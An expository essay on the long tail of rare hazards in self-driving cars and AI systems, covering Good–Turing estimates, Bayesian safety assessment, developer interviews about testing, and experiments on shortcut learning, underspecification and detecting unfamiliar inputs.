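A company doesn't know in advance whether the list of hazards it faces is short or long, but how often hazards repeat in its records is a clue. The same hazards keep coming back if the list is short, while almost every one is new if the list is long.

The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, turned this clue into an estimate. Suppose a company has logged N encounters with hazards, and N₁ of the hazards appear in the log exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be with a hazard not yet in the log is

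N₁/N

Let qᵢ be the probability that a given encounter is with hazard i. The chance that hazard i appears exactly once among N encounters is N × qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^(N−1). The chance that it is absent from the first N − 1 encounters and appears in the next is the same expression without the factor N, qᵢ × (1 − qᵢ)^(N−1). Summing both expressions over all hazards shows that the expected value of N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of hazards seen exactly once, equals the probability that the Nth encounter is with a hazard not seen before. Using N₁/N to estimate this probability doesn't require knowing how many hazards there are or how common each one is.

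In both imaginary cities, the car meets about 100 hazards in a million miles. With the short list, each hazard appears about ten times, so N₁ and the estimate are almost certainly zero. With the long list, the 100 hazards are probably all different, so the estimate is at or near 100%. In that case, the company should expect nearly all of its future encounters to be with hazards it has not seen.

The log has to include repeat encounters with hazards that the car now handles, because leaving them out would make every entry new. It must also be long enough, since after five encounters even the short list would give an estimate of about 66% on average. A log in which no hazard appears exactly once does not rule out a dangerous tail. If 3% of encounters came from a very long list, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them showed up among 100 entries. At one encounter per 10,000 miles,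 that 3% would mean one per 330,000 miles. This could be far too often if the failures are deadly, and Good–Turing estimates only how often unseen hazards will occur, not how much harm they will do.

### Why the list might be long

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, John Wentworth gives one reason to expect a long list of rare failures. If a car has 100 subsystems, and the failures that survive the easy fixes come from interactions among any six of them, he calculates that problems can occur in 100⁶, or a trillion, distinct places. If 30% of a car's problems were like this, he thinks engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one at a time and hardly make a difference.

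The trillion is too high because it counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups of six, which is still far too many to fix individually. One reader made the better objection that the possible failures may be numerous but unlikely. If a billion combinations each occurred once in 10²⁰ miles, a car would meet one of them every 100 billion miles, and we could ignore them all. To know whether the number of combinations matters, we need data on how often new problems appear.

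Another reader argued that large technology companies write extremely complex software by releasing it with bugs and then fixing them. Wentworth replied that this software is still full of bugs, and that the companies could not operate this way if even one bug in a hundred killed somebody. The two largely agreed in the end. Fixing bugs after release works only if the repairs can bring the failure rate below the level a particular use requires, which is very low for a car.

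Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" combines the number of possible situations with the rarity of the dangerous ones. It takes many variables to describe a driving scene, and critical combinations of them are so rare that most driving data contains almost no information about them. The effect on training is the noisy learning signal described earlier. Testing suffers in a similar way. If failures are independent and occur at rate p, the typical error in an estimate of p from n miles, as a fraction of p itself, is about

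1/√(np)

where np is the expected number of failures. A tester therefore needs about 100 failures to know the rate to within roughly 10%, however many miles that takes. For a hazard met once per billion miles, it takes 100 billion miles. Developers can reduce the distance by making critical events more frequent in simulation, but they have to know which events to simulate. Koopman tells of a self-driving test car in Australia that misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles would not have revealed this if the simulator had no kangaroos.

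### Clusters, updates and general lessons

The 3/n rule treats every mile as a separate trial, but the cars in a fleet run the same software and often meet the same conditions. If a thousand cars each drive a thousand miles in one city during one sunny week, their million miles cover only one week's weather. Koopman and colleagues list clock changes, floods, Halloween costumes and coordinated cyberattacks as events that could affect many vehicles together. A power cut in San Francisco similarly left many robotaxis in difficulty at the same time. This clustering makes a failure-free record less informative than the 3/n rule implies. It also weakens the plan to fix each problem when it first appears, because a hundred cars may fail before engineers have looked at the first failure.

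The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Every software update changes it, so on a strict reading the count of clean miles goes back to zero each time, and a company that updates every 10 million miles would never reach 275 million. This may be too strict, since most updates probably make the car safer, but some introduce new faults, and nobody can tell from the miles driven before an update whether it did. Strigini accepts Koopman's point that assuming an unchanging system in an unchanging environment is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because if the mileage would be insufficient even with nothing changing, a company that uses it to claim great safety is being overoptimistic.

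My two cities relied on a more pessimistic assumption, that each repair removes only one hazard.

Repairs prevent far more failures if each one fixes a whole family of similar hazards. Suppose the 100,000 hazards on the long list form 100 families of 1,000. The car meets each family once per million miles on average, so repairing the hazards met in a million miles would remove about 63% of the failures instead of 0.1%. With 10 families of 10,000, repairs would reduce failures as quickly on the long list as on the short one. For a Good–Turing estimate, two encounters should therefore count as the same hazard if the same repair would fix both.

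Some repairs clearly apply to many situations. A reader of Wentworth's essay points out that human drivers have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when the driver can't identify the object. A car could have a similar rule, though it might then brake for plastic bags. Other repairs do not reliably fix even the situation they target, as with the robotaxis and school buses mentioned earlier. How far repairs generalise is probably the most important unknown in the argument about long tails. A company could measure this by testing each repair on related cases that the engineers did not use to design it.

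### Combining mileage with earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the driving record. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a driverless car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it goes on the road. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can express that confidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as the miles accumulate. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details.

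Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence, ε the death rate that the designers aimed for, and p the higher death rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the worst-case odds that the true rate is at most p are approximately

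θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. In the main example, the designers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Initial odds | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |

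An assessor who is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But that is a very strong belief to start with, and by the same formula someone who was 95% sure would not need any test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. That would be good evidence about the faults the backup covers, but weaker evidence about hazards that neither the main software nor the backup can detect, which are the ones likely to remain in the long tail. Without further evidence, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal.

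One death can greatly increase the mileage needed. Suppose the assessor, again 90% confident at the start, wants to show a rate of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. This would take about 190 million miles with no deaths, but 3.9 billion with one. The assessor's initial statement is compatible with a belief that the car is almost perfect, and a death is strong evidence against that belief.

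The method can also apply existing evidence to a new city or software version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a failure in one city, enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that the car is no more dangerous in a second city, the car needs no more miles there. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor's strong initial confidence applied only to the first city. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replaced only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios.

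Poor records can make the method less cautious. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but a log might record only that it failed. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the analysis distinguishes the two types of error, the monitor must make about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as if the analysis ignores the difference. Under weaker initial assumptions, no number of correct decisions would restore that confidence.

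Salako and Muhammad also find that if the assessor doubts that the monitor's decisions are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then falls back towards zero. A very long clean run might mean that the monitor is reliable, or that an unreliable monitor has repeatedly met the same easy conditions. Their results apply only between significant changes to the software or its environment, unless the assessor uses a version of the method that models the change.

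A company can still use this kind of evidence to expand in stages. In earlier work that Salako and Muhammad describe, safe operation by a small fleet supports a prediction of safety for a limited period ahead, and the fleet grows as the evidence accumulates. This limits the harm from common hazards, which should appear while the fleet is small. A hazard met once per billion miles will probably not appear until the fleet is large.

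## What developers say about data, testing and deadlines

Developers who cannot wait for rare hazards to appear on the road have to search for them. Several research groups have asked the people who build and test automated systems how they choose which conditions to cover and what stops them from covering more.

### How teams decide that they have tested enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who work on self-driving systems, each at a different company, in six countries. Their teams take test scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge and recorded drives, or generate them by computer. They run many of these in simulation and use real hardware, closed tracks and public roads for what simulation can't show. They keep adding scenarios, but none of the nine reported an established method for telling when the scenarios cover enough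 situations. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the answer is unclear. Two described waiting until they had enough driving data and the car's behaviour stayed consistent with expectations. But a car could behave just as consistently before it has met many of the rare hazards it will face.

Testing is less formal for products built on language models. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build such products, mostly on another company's model. Twelve begin with "vibe checks", in which they try some prompts and judge the answers by feel. Thirteen had trouble choosing an evaluation method, and some tested only the "happy path", in which the user does what the designer expects. Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks for catching qualities that formal scores miss. That seems right, but people who choose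 prompts by intuition will mostly test situations they can already imagine.

The fullest account for language-model agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in service or on trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring in service. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's output.

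Many of these teams compensate by restricting the agent. Of 60 respondents, 68% let it take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and some of the interviewed teams only let it read data and suggest actions. These limits in effect give the agent a narrow operational design domain, which is a sensible precaution as long as the people checking its work notice the errors. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and teams may have loosened the limits since.

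### Why rare cases are missing from the data

The best-known explanation is that data work carries little prestige. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States about high-stakes uses of AI such as cancer detection and lending. They introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes harm downstream. They put the prevalence of cascades at 92%, describe them as invisible, delayed and often avoidable, and attribute them to ordinary AI practices that undervalue data quality. The 92% does not measure how many interviewees thought that data work went unrewarded.

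*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, mostly about cars. One engineer described a driving model whose training data had an uneven mix of regions, which biased the direction the model drove. The model was end-to-end, so engineers could diagnose such faults only by experiment.

Rare cases also take more work to collect, reproduce and label. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at ten self-driving companies and then surveyed 100 people in the field. Of the survey respondents, 76% had tested lane changes in the real world and 72% had tested following another car, compared with 44% for rain, 33% for snow and 28% for emergency braking. Rarity can't fully explain these differences, because only 33% had tested intersections,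 which are common. Two of the ten interviewees said that setting up scenarios on a test track often took two weeks to a month. Even in simulation, describing a simple scene in which a car cuts into the lane takes 258 lines of code in one widely used format.

In the survey, 63% of developers rated finding corner cases as important or very important, and 68% said the same of better tools for labelling data. But when they chose scenarios to test, 80% drew on common driving scenes and only 23% on accident reports. The percentages are rough, since only about 5% of the 1,978 people invited gave complete answers, and 54% of these respondents worked in research institutes. The survey is also about five years old.

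Some of the most important data may be impossible to collect in the usual way. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which by this person's estimate account for 95% of fatal accidents.

The same interviewee uses artificial scenarios to fill such gaps. Another warned that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones closely resemble the originals, so they enlarge the dataset without adding much variety. Quality checks can also introduce errors. One team trains a first model, runs it over all the data and treats an unusually high loss as a sign of a labelling mistake. This finds many real mistakes, but a rare scene with a correct label can also produce a high loss, and reviewers who don't recognise the scene may replace the correct label with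 a wrong one.

### Problems that belong to no one

Even when the data exists, responsibility for it may be divided. Two of the 16 people Gopinath and colleagues interviewed said teams own particular data sources, models or checks, but nobody owns the chain connecting them. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary of the 2021 study, lists data collectors, annotators, model developers and legal and licensing teams among those who may be involved.

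It can also be unclear who decides what counts as good performance. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, ten of whom had trouble agreeing with co-workers on what an evaluation was for. One called a meeting and discovered that the designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", which measures whether an answer is based on the customer's documents, partly because it was the option the managers rejected least. A measure chosen this way can easily leave out conditions that nobody at the meeting was thinking about.

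The most common complaint, raised by 17 of the 19 interviewees, was that they could not turn test results into improvements. When a product scores badly, the fault might lie in the prompt, the model, the document search or some combination. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product if its scores were bad, but nobody would answer.

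These accounts are about data and measurement. They make it plausible that requirements for rare conditions go unwritten for similar reasons, but they don't show it directly.

### Deadlines and headline figures

Two of the nine people in Song and colleagues' study said that limits on time, equipment and development schedules can reduce test coverage or force teams to accept known limitations. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees said that when an evaluation finds a problem late in development, everyone decides to release the product and deal with the problem later, and the company is then "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". Another said that some teams launch without evaluating at all. A few interviews can't show how often this happens. Nearly every company has deadlines, including companies that handle rare cases well, so a deadline alone does not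 explain a failure.

There is also some evidence that managers' need for simple figures affects what teams report. A data scientist working on content moderation chose the F₁ score because colleagues could follow one number, even if they didn't know what it meant. F₁ combines precision P, the share of flagged posts that are really harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful posts that the system flags:

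F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

A system with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 0.72, as one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The first misses 40% of harmful posts and the second misses 10%, but a manager who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

Public benchmarks seem to matter less to product teams than one might expect. At least six of the 19 interviewees consult benchmarks or leaderboards when they choose a model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on their own product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for their product. Researchers may feel more pressure to use benchmarks. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise an earlier study of language-generation specialists, mostly academics, in which 77% said they evaluated systems primarily to report results in papers.

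Ease of measurement may also influence what companies build. Among 66 respondents with deployed agents, 80% wanted higher productivity and 12% wanted to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues point out that a team can measure productivity by timing a task, but confirming a reduction in risk takes much longer. The responses fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people shift effort towards what is measured, but agents may simply be better at saving time than at reducing risk.

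None of these studies links a pressure that interviewees described to a particular accident. The researchers promised anonymity, which probably made people more candid but prevents outsiders from matching a complaint to a product. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame a deadline than their own judgement. Song and colleagues recruited seven of their nine participants through existing contacts, and van der Maden and colleagues suspect that their sample leans towards people already interested in evaluation. If so, other teams may test even less than that study suggests. Linking a deadline to an accident would require the company's schedules, test records and internal messages. Accident investigators can sometimes get such records, as they did when they examined Uber's safety management.

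### Collecting cases or teaching systems to reason

Developers also disagree about the remedy. Olson, the May Mobility chief executive, compares the usual approach to Pokémon, in which players try to collect every creature. He told Tech Brew that this doesn't work for edge cases because there are so many rare situations that new ones keep appearing. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can handle unfamiliar situations by reasoning about them. Olson thinks a car that understands how people and the world behave needs far less data than the hundreds of millions of miles needed by one that learns by rote.

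iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data for its customers, takes the opposite position, that developers must explicitly train vehicles for obscure events. The robotaxi company Motional says that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, and has built a system to find the useful part automatically.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a blog post from a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, describes a more elaborate way to collect cases. One of the company's tools, Meteor, looks for recurring failures and proposes a cause, such as the model giving too little importance to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, checks whether the weakness is real and selects examples for training. A second tool, Genario, generates synthetic versions of the scene with different weather,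 lighting and road layouts.

All these companies sell products or services based on the approach they recommend, so their claims are positions rather than findings. Mobileye's post gives no figures for how much its tools reduce failures, and Olson gave no test results for reasoning. His comparison also somewhat overrates teenage drivers, who crash much more often than experienced ones.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Mobileye accepts that more data is "necessary, but not sufficient". It wants to fix whole families of similar failures rather than collect every case, and it deliberately leaves out "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so rare that they will essentially never recur. Olson's argument is strongest for those events, because there is no data to collect. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, likewise argues that developers who can't train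 a car on an exact situation have to give it some ability to cope with unfamiliar ones.

Relying on reasoning may make a car's behaviour harder to check and correct. Carlson expects end-to-end models to give cars more ability to reason, but one of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees found such models far harder to debug than systems made of separate modules. Two of Song and colleagues' participants said that established ways of arguing that a system is safe are harder to apply to complex AI systems. A company might therefore gain a car that copes with more surprises but have more trouble demonstrating this and fixing the car's failures.

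To compare the two kinds of system fairly, testers would leave a whole family of situations, such as animals on the road, out of the training data for both and then test both on it. The developer who collects cases could then add a few examples, and the testers could measure how far the improvement extends to animals not in those examples. If a few examples were enough for the system to handle most of the family, Olson's objection would be much weaker. If the system improved only on the animals in the examples, collecting cases would be as endless as he says.

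## Experiments on models trained with narrow data

Experimenters choose what a model learns from, so they can separate the effect of missing data from the effects of deadlines or poor management, which researchers can't do from interviews. They leave a condition out of the training data, or find one that the data barely covers, and then measure how the model behaves under that condition.

### Two rules that fit the same data

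Most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can label them correctly by recognising either the animal or the pasture. In a 2018 example that became standard, Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona described how image classifiers often failed to recognise a cow on a beach. They also tested models on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, where each camera's background stays the same. The models had learned to use the background as a shortcut, so they made many more errors at locations missing from their training data than on new photographs from familiar locations.

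A system that takes actions can learn the wrong goal in a similar way. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles and monsters skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

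In both experiments, the right rule and the wrong one gave almost the same answers in training. Sometimes, though, a shortcut gives better answers than the right rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink could carry information that the rest of the photograph lacked, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse.

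D'Amour and colleagues are more interested in cases where the data gives no reason to prefer the shortcut. Many different models would then score equally well, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They call such a training procedure underspecified. An epidemic provides a simple example. Let β be the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and D the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

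β − 1/D

Early case counts determine the growth rate, β − 1/D, but not the transmission rate β and the infectious period D separately. The growth rate is 0.2, or about 22% a day, both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. Yet about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with D = 10, compared with about 4.5% with D = 2. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the program's search. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish between such pairs, but more early case counts would hardly help.

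### Fifty models that differ only by chance

If a shortcut gives better answers in training, every model trained on that data should learn it, but if training is underspecified, models that differ only in an arbitrary detail should fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by varying the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as a network's starting values.

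One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs and differing only in their random seed. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, which shared earlier training on about 300 million other images and differed only in the final stage of training. All the copies were tested on ordinary ImageNet test photographs, versions of those photographs with severe artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

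| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: spread between copies | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: spread between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

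The spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. The ResNet copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their spread on pixelated ones was more than 20 times as large. If the scores on pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart.

The averages matter more than the spread between copies, though. Pixelation reduced the ResNet copies' average accuracy by 56 points, and even the best seed would have recovered only a few of them. Underspecification doesn't explain why all the copies do badly, only why they differ.

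The effect also appears in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a system, based on BERT, that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Every version was between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test. The researchers then used sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to someone in a given profession, but the wording alone was enough to identify the person. The correlation between a version's answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on gender much more than others with nearly the same test score.

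### Why an ordinary test cannot choose between them

Developers usually test a model on examples drawn at random from the same source as the training data. A condition missing from that source affects neither the test score nor the average loss, so a model that always fails in that condition can get the same score as one that never fails in it.

Including a few examples of a rare condition in a test doesn't help much. Suppose the condition makes up 0.1% of a 10,000-example test, and one model gets 20% of those cases wrong while another gets 50% wrong. The difference is about three errors, or 0.03 percentage points. For a model with 76% accuracy, random variation in which examples are in the test typically moves the score by about 0.4 points.

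D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between the ResNet copies' ordinary scores and their performance on damaged photographs, and all the confidence intervals included zero. A developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would therefore learn almost nothing about how it handles damage. The correlations between different kinds of damage were also weak, so a good result on pixelation did little to predict performance on motion blur.

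D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each behaviour that an application requires. A tester can report results separately for each group of people or conditions, collect data from a new setting, or change one detail that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. These tests can reveal differences between models that an ordinary test misses, but only in the respects that somebody thought to test.

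A theoretical result in the same paper shows how serious this limit could be. For a simple kind of neural network, the researchers could find a small change to the inputs that roughly tripled one trained model's error but hardly affected another model trained the same way. The harmful change depended on random choices made during training. This means that a model can pass a stress test that a nearly identical model fails, and that testing with a different change may reverse their ranking. The researchers chose the change to do as much damage as possible, so the result doesn't show that such changes are common in use.

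### Road works before and after targeted training

Road works are a less artificial test than pixelated photographs, and robotaxis in service have had trouble with them. *WorkDrive* (2026) explains that road works are difficult for driving models because, in normal driving, the models learn to rely on lane markings, permanent signs and a stable road layout, all of which road works may alter or remove.

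Training examples of road work are also scarce. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *ROADWork*, searched nearly 45 million frames of driving video. Software picked out almost 100,000 candidates, and people kept 5,078 of them, about one frame in 9,000. The researchers added their own recordings and images from other sources to assemble 9,650 labelled images, mostly from 18 US cities. They then compared models trained on this data with models that were not.

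| Task | Without training on road works | With training on road works |
|---|---|---|
| Find and outline objects such as cones and arrow boards (average precision, out of 100) | 0.2 to 4.2 | 29.9 to 39.0 |
| Describe the scene (similarity in content to human descriptions, out of 100) | 9.9 | 42.7 |
| Predict the path to drive (share of predictions within half a degree) | 67.2% | 75.3% |

The first row has the largest gap, but it compares different kinds of models rather than the same models before and after training. The untrained models were general-purpose systems that search for any object a user names, while the trained ones were conventional detectors. A general-purpose system may do badly partly because it doesn't know the term "temporary traffic control message board", even if it could easily learn to recognise the object. Still, a conventional detector trained on a few thousand relevant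 images did far better than systems trained on vastly more data of other kinds.

For scene descriptions, Ghosh and colleagues tested the same vision-language model, LLaVA, before and after training. LLaVA takes images and text as input and answers in text. After training, it wrote fewer uninformative sentences, though some of its improvement may come from learning to write in the style of the human descriptions. It still described things that weren't there, but did so less when given the output of the trained object detector.

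Of the tasks, path prediction is the closest to actual driving. Both versions of the path model learned from the same videos of cars passing through road works and differed only in the part that labels objects in the scene. Better labels improved the predictions by eight percentage points, a much smaller gain than in the other tasks. An angle of half a degree is about 44 centimetres to the side at 50 metres.

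Training on one kind of road works helped somewhat with others. The detector was trained on images from the United States but also found road works in photographs from Europe and Asia. But cities use different equipment, and a detector trained on labelled images from one city, then adapted with unlabelled images from the others, scored 5 points lower on cones and 21 points lower on vertical panels than one trained on labelled images from all the cities. After training on road works, general-purpose models did as well or almost as well on common driving data as they had before.

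### What larger models have and haven't fixed

The results for BiT suggest that size and broad training help a lot. Its accuracy was 34 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs, while ResNet's was 50 points lower. The comparison is rough because ObjectNet covers fewer categories, but BiT also did better on every kind of image damage. However, BiT's copies varied more with the choice of seed than ResNet's did on ObjectNet and on altered contrast.

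The vision-language models of 2025 still had difficulty driving through road works. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could plan paths through the scenes in ROADWork. Three were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and three were built for driving. The researchers counted a plan as a failure if it was more than 50 pixels from the human driver's path on average and more than 100 pixels away at the end. By this standard, the models failed in most of their attempts in 70% to 82% of the scenarios. The driving models did no better than the general-purpose ones. Newer models may do better.

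Targeted training on ROADWork raised Qwen2.5-VL's average error, calculated from the results for eight types of difficult scene, from about 146 pixels to 208. Liao and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and used it to turn past failures into rules and short programs, which the system retrieves for similar scenes. This reduced the average error to either 55 or 86 pixels, as the paper gives conflicting figures.

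They also ran a small version of an experiment that could help settle whether it is better to collect cases or to reason about new ones. They left out every example of turning within road works, where the six models' paths had ended an average of 514 pixels from the human driver's, and measured the same error for their own system.

| Failures the system could draw on | Error at the end of the path when turning |
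|---|---|
| One other type of scene | 703 pixels |
| Seven other types of scene | 275 pixels |
| All eight types, including turning | 127 pixels |

Repairs for other types of scene therefore also helped with turning, which supports the view that one repair can fix a family of similar hazards. But examples of turning halved the error that remained. All eight types also involve road works, so the result doesn't show that the repairs would help with an unrelated hazard, such as a horse in a tunnel.

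Studies from 2026 suggest that a model's general knowledge helps with driving only in certain forms. *Vision and Language* (2026) added general image-and-text features to a path planner and found no improvement on Waymo's driving data. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) also used Waymo data but gave its planner written descriptions of the specific hazards in each scene, and it reports better planning than existing methods. For road works, *SAGE* (2026) found that the car's path ended closer to the human driver's when the planner used a vision-language model's path as one factor in ranking several candidates than when the car followed the model's path directly. Ranking works only if the candidates include a good path.

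Speed is another obstacle. Tang and colleagues had a large model write the hazard descriptions in advance, which a car on the road can't do. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took about five seconds per scene, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 70 metres. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider the conflict between slow reasoning and split-second control unresolved.

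### Noticing that an input is unfamiliar

A car that can't handle road works might still be safe if it recognised the problem in time to slow down or ask for help. Many methods calculate a score δ(x) for how familiar an input x is and compare it with a threshold λ:

- treat x as familiar if δ(x) ≥ λ
- treat x as unfamiliar if δ(x) < λ

Raising the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

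The score can come from the model's confidence in its answer, or from the distance between the new input and the training data. To measure distance, the program compares the network's internal representation of the new image with those of the most similar training images. Schmidt and colleagues also use models that assign an amount of evidence κ to each of K possible labels. The uncertainty is then

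u = K / (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_K)

With ten labels and a κ of 1 for each, u is 1. If the evidence adds up to 100, u falls to 0.1. Calculating u for each pixel can reveal a strange object in an otherwise normal scene, while a score for the whole image is better suited to detecting fog or darkness.

A model's confidence can become unreliable in the very conditions where a warning is needed. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in random seed. The models' predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well for the four types of camera used in training. With a fifth type, their probabilities were wrong in noticeably different ways.

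Another possible warning sign is disagreement between copies of a model. Figures from D'Amour and colleagues show how an alarm would perform if it went off whenever two copies gave different answers, although the researchers didn't test one.

| Result | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| ObjectNet photographs that cause no alarm | 49.1% | 74.7% |
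| ObjectNet photographs with no alarm and a wrong answer | at least 23% | at least 23% |

The last row follows from the accuracy figures. Two BiT copies agree on 74.7% of ObjectNet photographs, but each is right on only about 52.0%, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%. More copies, or copies with less shared training, would probably catch more errors, but an alarm based on disagreement can't catch a mistake that all the copies make.

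An alarm for one known condition can also miss most cases of it. Ghosh and colleagues used Detic, a general-purpose detector, to look for road works in two existing collections of driving photographs. In the first collection, Detic found 32 images of road works, while a detector trained on ROADWork found 411. In the second, Detic found 125 and the trained detector found 558. Detic missed at least 92% of the road works in the first collection and 78% in the second.

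Miss rates for driving systems in general are harder to establish. Schmidt and colleagues found no benchmark for testing whole-image alarms on models that label every pixel of a road scene, so they created one by adding artificial fog to photographs. The miss rate for snow or smoke could be quite different from the rate measured on this fog. Some dangers also involve nothing unfamiliar. A child may be about to run out from behind a parked car, but the camera image shows only the car, and parked cars appear in any training set.

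### From errors on images to harm

Most of these experiments measure how far an answer is from a human's, not how dangerous it is. For example, in scenes where the car has to borrow another lane to get past road works, the paths from Liao and colleagues' system were on average 22 pixels from the human driver's, compared with 176 for the six original models. Yet 17% of the system's paths hit an obstacle or another road user, compared with 12% for the original models. The researchers say this is because a correct path sometimes has to run close to the equipment, where a small error is enough to cause a collision.

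Large errors can also be harmless. The tests use recorded images, so the car has no chance to correct itself. In one sequence from Ghosh and colleagues, the predicted path would have hit objects in the road works, but the model corrected it as the camera came closer. Whether a real car would correct its path in time depends on its speed, its brakes and how early the error disappears, none of which can be measured from recorded images.

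## Language-model agents outside tidy test conditions

Language-model agents are tested in working environments, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows, but these environments are usually tidy. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks for a change to a flight or an order, and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, each with one right answer. In both, the tools normally work and the agent can get all the information it needs. In real use, a customer may leave out a detail, a supplier may change its data format overnight, and often nobody checks the result.

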